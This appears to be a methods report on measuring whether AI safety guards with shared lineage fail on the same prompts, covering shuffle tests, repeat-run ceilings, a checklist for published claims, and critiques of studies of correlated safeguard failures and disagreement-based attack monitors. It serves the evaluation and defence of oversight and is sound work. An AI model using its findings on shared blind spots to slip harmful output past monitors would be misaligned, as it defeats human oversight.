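For each shuffle, the analyst has to redo every step that uses lineage, using the shuffled labels. For example, the grouping method leaves a pair's relatives out of the difficulty estimate. If the analyst always left out the real relatives, the real arrangement would be adjusted differently from the shuffled ones, making the comparison unfair.

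Shuffling also assumes that the guards would be interchangeable if lineage had no effect. This fails if related guards are alike for other reasons, such as size or policy. To account for size, the analyst can restrict the shuffling to guards of similar size, but this leaves fewer arrangements. Eight guards in four related pairs allow 105 arrangements. If two of the lineages consist of small guards and two of large ones, only 3 × 3 = 9 remain, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/9, or about 0.11.

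With the same restriction, the laboratory can test one part of lineage at a time. In the proposed experiment with 18 guards (three base models, three datasets and two seeds), it would shuffle the base-model labels only among guards trained on the same data. This preserves the effect of the data and leaves 121,500 arrangements, more than enough for a small p-value.

### Why five guards or 100 items settle little

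The number of arrangements sets a lower limit on the p-value, however large the lineage effect is.

| Panel | Distinct arrangements | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 guards: two related pairs | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 guards: two related pairs, one guard without relatives | 15 | 0.067 |
| 6 guards: three related pairs | 15 | 0.067 |
| 6 guards: two related pairs, two guards without relatives | 45 | 0.022 |
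| 8 guards: four related pairs | 105 | 0.010 |
| 10 guards: five related pairs | 945 | 0.001 |

However five guards are divided into lineages, there are at most 15 arrangements, so a panel of five can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even with more items. With six guards, having two with no relatives is better than having three pairs.

Too few items also make the estimate of the lineage effect imprecise. In the invented test set of 1,000 prompts, the interval for the difference in φ between a related and an unrelated pair ran from about 0.02 to 0.21. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so with 100 prompts of the same composition it would be 3.2 times as wide, from about −0.19 to 0.41. The expected lineage effect would be only 1.35 joint failures, so one or two prompts could reverse the result. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would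 take about 3,600 prompts.

Averaging over several related pairs gives a more precise estimate from the same prompts, because each guard's independent mistakes partly cancel out. It does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because every pair is tested on the same ones.

### Repeat runs as a ceiling

Some guards give different outputs when they receive the same prompt twice, which limits how strongly their outputs can correlate with another guard's. To estimate this limit, the analyst can run each such guard twice on the whole test set and calculate φ between the two runs. If two guards have repeat-run values of r₁ and r₂, and the randomness in their outputs is independent, the highest φ to expect between them is √(r₁r₂). For repeat-run values of 0.8 and 0.5, the ceiling is 0.63.

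The interpretation of a φ between two guards depends on the ceiling. In the running example, the related pair has a φ of 0.52 on the 950 correctly labeled prompts. If each guard's 80% or 20% chance of missing a hard prompt applied independently on every run, two runs of one guard would also have a φ of 0.52. The second related guard would then add no more than a rerun of the first. If each guard always repeated its verdicts, the ceiling would be 1, and a φ of 0.52 would mean that the related guards differ much more than two runs of one guard.

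### Company and architecture in multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues used a regression to test whether language models with a shared origin make the same mistakes. Each observation is a pair of models, and the outcome is how often the two give the same wrong answer on questions they both miss.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Pairs | 60,726 | 2,485 |
| Agreement for an average pair with nothing in common | 0.398 | 0.602 |
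| Added by the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by the same architecture | 0.076 | Not included |

In the résumé ratings, the correlation between two models' deviations from the human ratings was 0.021 higher when the same company made both models, but the standard error was 0.012, so the effect could be zero.

On Helm, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by 0.136, six times the effect of sharing a company. A researcher who ignored accuracy could easily mistake the similarity of two strong models for an effect of lineage.

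The reported standard errors treat the pairs as independent samples, and Kim and colleagues describe no correction for pairs that share a model. This affects some coefficients more than others. Ignoring the accuracy terms, if half of the unexplained variation on Helm came from differences in how much individual models tend to agree with all others, the standard error of the average agreement would be about six times too small. The standard error of the company effect would be only about 1.2 times too small, because that effect is a difference between two groups of pairs, and most of a model's general tendency to agree appears in both groups and cancels out.

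Differences between companies are a more serious concern. According to the list of models, 228 of the Helm pairs consist of two models from the same company, and 111 of those come from Google and Meta. Because the companies contribute unequally, the 228 pairs carry about as much information about companies in general as 5.6 companies contributing equally. If the true effect varied between companies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error for companies in general would be at least 0.021, as large as the estimated effect. The Hugging Face effects are more robust. They would lose significance only if their standard errors were too small by a factor of 11 for company and 52 for architecture.

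The regression also has no term for item difficulty, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be harder than others. This matters because each pair of models misses a different set of questions, and some questions have a more tempting wrong answer than others. Suppose that when two unrelated models both miss a question, they give the same wrong answer 66% of the time if the question has a tempting wrong answer and 33% of the time otherwise. A pair with 60% of its joint mistakes on questions with a tempting wrong answer would then score about 0.03 higher than a pair with 50%, even though the models in both pairs are unrelated. That difference is larger than the company effect on Helm, so the missing term casts more doubt on the Helm result than on the larger Hugging Face ones.

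"Architecture" in this regression is the name of the software class that runs the model, not the model's ancestry, and unrelated developers can use the same class. The list gives Falcon3 models and a DeepSeek model the same Llama class as Meta's own models. It also gives one model based on Microsoft's Phi-3 a Mistral class, so the regression treats it as different from other Phi-3 models. Both kinds of error tend to pull the estimate toward zero, so the effect of sharing an actual base model may be larger than 0.076. The company variable has a similar problem, because it treats the Google and Writer models that gave nearly identical wrong answers as unrelated.

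### Seven safeguards around one chat model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the correlation between the failures of seven safeguards for a chat model, where a failure means that a harmful behavior got past the safeguard. They tested 100 behaviors and ran the test three times. One safeguard, a guard classifier, stopped nearly everything, which left few failures to correlate, so the main results come from the 15 pairs among the other six. Two safeguards could both fail on one behavior without having seen the same prompt, so these figures are not directly comparable with φ on shared items.

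Across the 15 pairs, φ averaged 0.585. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behavior succeeded without any safeguard, the average fell 71%, to 0.171. On a second chat model, the same adjustment lowered the average by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187.

The remainder of 0.171 isn't good evidence that the safeguards share anything besides difficulty, because three runs give only a rough measure of how hard a behavior is. Suppose that difficulty is the only link and that any two runs, with or without a safeguard, have the same correlation ρ. If the analyst measures difficulty by the average of k runs without a safeguard, the correlation that remains after adjusting for it is

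ρ / (1 + kρ).

With ρ = 0.585 and k = 3, the formula predicts a remaining correlation of 0.21, slightly more than the observed 0.171. For the second chat model it predicts 0.15, slightly less than the observed 0.187. The predicted drops are therefore 64% and 46%, compared with observed drops of 71% and 34%, so noise in the difficulty measure could explain much of the difference between the two models.

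A second method gave a similar result. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model with one difficulty per behavior, estimated from all the runs, including those with safeguards. It predicted an average φ of 0.487 from difficulty alone, which is 83% of the observed value.

The table gives the φ remaining for each pair after the first adjustment. The two probes are small classifiers trained on the same pool of examples, and both take the chat model's internal activations as input. The likelihood filter and the anomaly statistic both flag unusual text. The refusal prompt is an instruction encouraging the chat model to refuse, and the voting method compares the model's responses to several altered copies of a prompt.

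| | Anomaly statistic | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe | Refusal prompt | Voting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.169 | 0.069 | 0.126 | 0.207 | 0.122 |
| Anomaly statistic | | 0.222 | 0.234 | 0.201 | 0.133 |
| Middle-layer probe | | | 0.268 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| Early-layer probe | | | | 0.261 | 0.205 |
| Refusal prompt | | | | | 0.135 |

The remaining correlation is highest between the two probes, as expected from shared training data. But it is almost as high, at 0.261, between the early-layer probe and the refusal prompt, which has no training data.

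These numbers give a small example of the shuffle test. If only the probes count as related, there are 15 ways to choose one pair from six safeguards. The probe pair has the highest value, so p = 1/15 = 0.067, the lowest p-value possible here. If safeguards with similar mechanisms also count as related, the likelihood filter and the anomaly statistic form a second related pair, and the two pairs' values sum to 0.437. Of the 45 ways to choose two separate pairs, six give a sum at least that large, so p = 0.13.

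The correlation between repeat runs serves as a ceiling for the correlation between safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with no safeguard, φ between runs averaged 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The study therefore found no pair of safeguards whose failures were clearly more correlated than those of two runs without a safeguard.

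A single repeat would have been misleading, because the three comparisons between runs on the second chat model gave 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Dividing each pair's φ by its ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because the ceilings are too uncertain. On the first chat model, this gave values above 1, which are impossible for a correlation, for eight of the 21 pairs.

Some of the variation between runs came from the grader, a language model that judged whether each response was harmful. When it graded the same input twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. Two gradings of identical responses had an average φ of 0.926, so most of the variation between runs had other causes. A second grader agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa between 0.33 and 0.59). One of the researchers also labeled 618 responses, mostly ones chosen because they were hard to judge. When these labels replaced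 the grader's, the repeat-run φ fell slightly, from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair's φ exceeded it.

The study also shows that safeguards can look perfectly correlated without sharing a blind spot. When all the safeguards received the same 800 prompts, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. The φ between them was 1, but each also had a φ of 1 with the unprotected chat model. Reporting how many items each classifier catches makes such cases easy to identify.

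Alotaibi and Ahmed compared different mechanisms around one chat model. Of the pairs they analyzed, only the two probes shared training data, so their results are more informative about how to adjust for difficulty and noise than about guards with different ancestries.

### Numerical estimates by related models

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compares related with unrelated models directly, but on numerical guesses. It measures error as the number of powers of ten between a model's estimate and the recorded answer. Two models' errors have an average correlation of 0.827, partly because a few questions have enormous or tiny answers. Methods that limit the influence of those questions give correlations of 0.64 to 0.67.

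Pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for other pairs (p = 0.36). The difference was clearer for pairs from the same generation of a family, which had a correlation of 0.871, compared with 0.824 for all other pairs (p = 0.02). This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that a shared base model matters much more than similar pretraining.

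The evidence is thin, however. Judging by the list of models, all six same-generation pairs are from Alibaba's Qwen family, as are 21 of the 22 same-family pairs, so the result could be specific to Qwen. The p-values also come from comparing pairs and do not account for the same model appearing in several of them.

Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers barely changed the size of the errors, but it could change their correlation more. The audit looked for questions on which the models agreed with one another but were far from the recorded answer. If the recorded answer to such a question is wrong, every model gets a large error in the same direction.

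The numbers don't apply to guards, because a numerical error has a size and a direction, while a guard's verdict is only right or wrong. Even when guards provide scores, the correlation between their scores is larger than the φ between their failures, as in the earlier example of matched thresholds.

The use of repeat runs does carry over to guards. When one model answered the same question twice, the error correlation between its answers was 0.906. Between different models it was 0.591, or 65% of the ceiling set by repeat runs of one model. This agrees with the 0.64 to 0.67 found by the more robust methods and suggests that 0.827 overstates the similarity of a typical pair. An analyst testing guards should compare single runs with single runs, because averaging many runs removes random variation and raises the correlation between guards.

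An analyst can also repeat the comparison between related and unrelated models with narrower definitions of "related", from the same company to the same model family to the same base model. If shared lineage causes the remaining correlation, the difference between related and unrelated pairs should generally grow as the definition narrows.

### Disagreement and writing style as substitutes for ancestry

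Some studies measure differences between models that are easy to confuse with lineage. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied a monitoring method that compares two safety classifiers' scores and treats a large disagreement as a warning that someone may be trying to fool one of them. Architecture diversity explained 1.1% of the variance (p = 0.070), so Leong found no strong evidence that it made the method work.

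This result concerns how well disagreement reveals an attack, not how often two classifiers fail together on ordinary test items. The comparison used only four classifiers, and Leong notes that it cannot rule out an effect. Shuffling labels among four classifiers gives at most six arrangements, so a test based on that shuffling could never give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. The reported p-value must therefore come from a test whose sample consists of some unit more numerous than classifiers. Such a test can describe these four classifiers, but it provides little evidence about others.

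Tieman and Markou measured how similarly 38 language models write. They compressed pairs of responses together and separately, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. To remove similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often, they repeated the measurement with the bytes shuffled and subtracted the similarity this predicted. They then tested whether models that write less alike also make fewer of the same mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

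Models that wrote more alike tended to share more mistakes, though the relationship was modest. After adjustment for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Without the adjustment for meaning, the correlation was −0.148. The chance-corrected rate of shared mistakes averaged 0.167 in the fifth of pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 in the fifth that wrote least alike.

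They handle overlapping pairs better than Kim and colleagues do, by resampling models instead of treating pairs as separate samples. Even with 703 pairs, the resulting interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. Analysts can resample lineages in the same way to draw conclusions about guards beyond their own panel, provided the panel contains enough lineages.

Writing style is an uncertain guide to ancestry because it also depends on instructions and settings, and related models can learn to write differently. Tieman and Markou count only three of their 703 pairs as siblings, so almost all of the association comes from pairs they do not regard as closely related. The method could still help an analyst look for undisclosed relatives among guards that explain their verdicts in writing, but there is little text to compare if a guard only outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

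### A checklist for published claims

These questions help to judge a claim that related guards fail together.

1. Did the study compare related guards with unrelated ones on the same items?
2. What does "related" mean? The study should name the exact base model, the training data and the teacher, not just a company or a software class.
3. Who labeled the test items? People should have reread at least the items that most guards failed, and no labeling model should have relatives on the panel.
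4. Do the related and unrelated pairs have the same failure rates, with misses and false alarms counted separately?
5. How did the researchers measure difficulty, and if they estimated it from the panel, did the panel include enough unrelated guards?
6. Did anyone select the items by running a model related to some of the guards?
7. How many lineages with at least two guards did the study include? Hundreds of pairs from two companies are still evidence about two companies.
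8. Does the p-value come from shuffling or resampling classifiers? If the test treats pairs as independent, its p-value may be much too small. With five guards or fewer, no shuffle test can give a p-value below 0.05.
9. Is there a confidence interval for the difference between related and unrelated pairs? Separate intervals for the two groups don't answer the question, and an interval based on 100 items will usually be too wide to be useful.
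10. How high is φ between repeat runs of the same guard? Without this ceiling, a reader cannot tell whether a moderate φ means that two guards differ or that their outputs are noisy.
11. How many extra joint failures does the effect amount to at the thresholds operators use? A small p-value can accompany an effect too small to influence a purchase.
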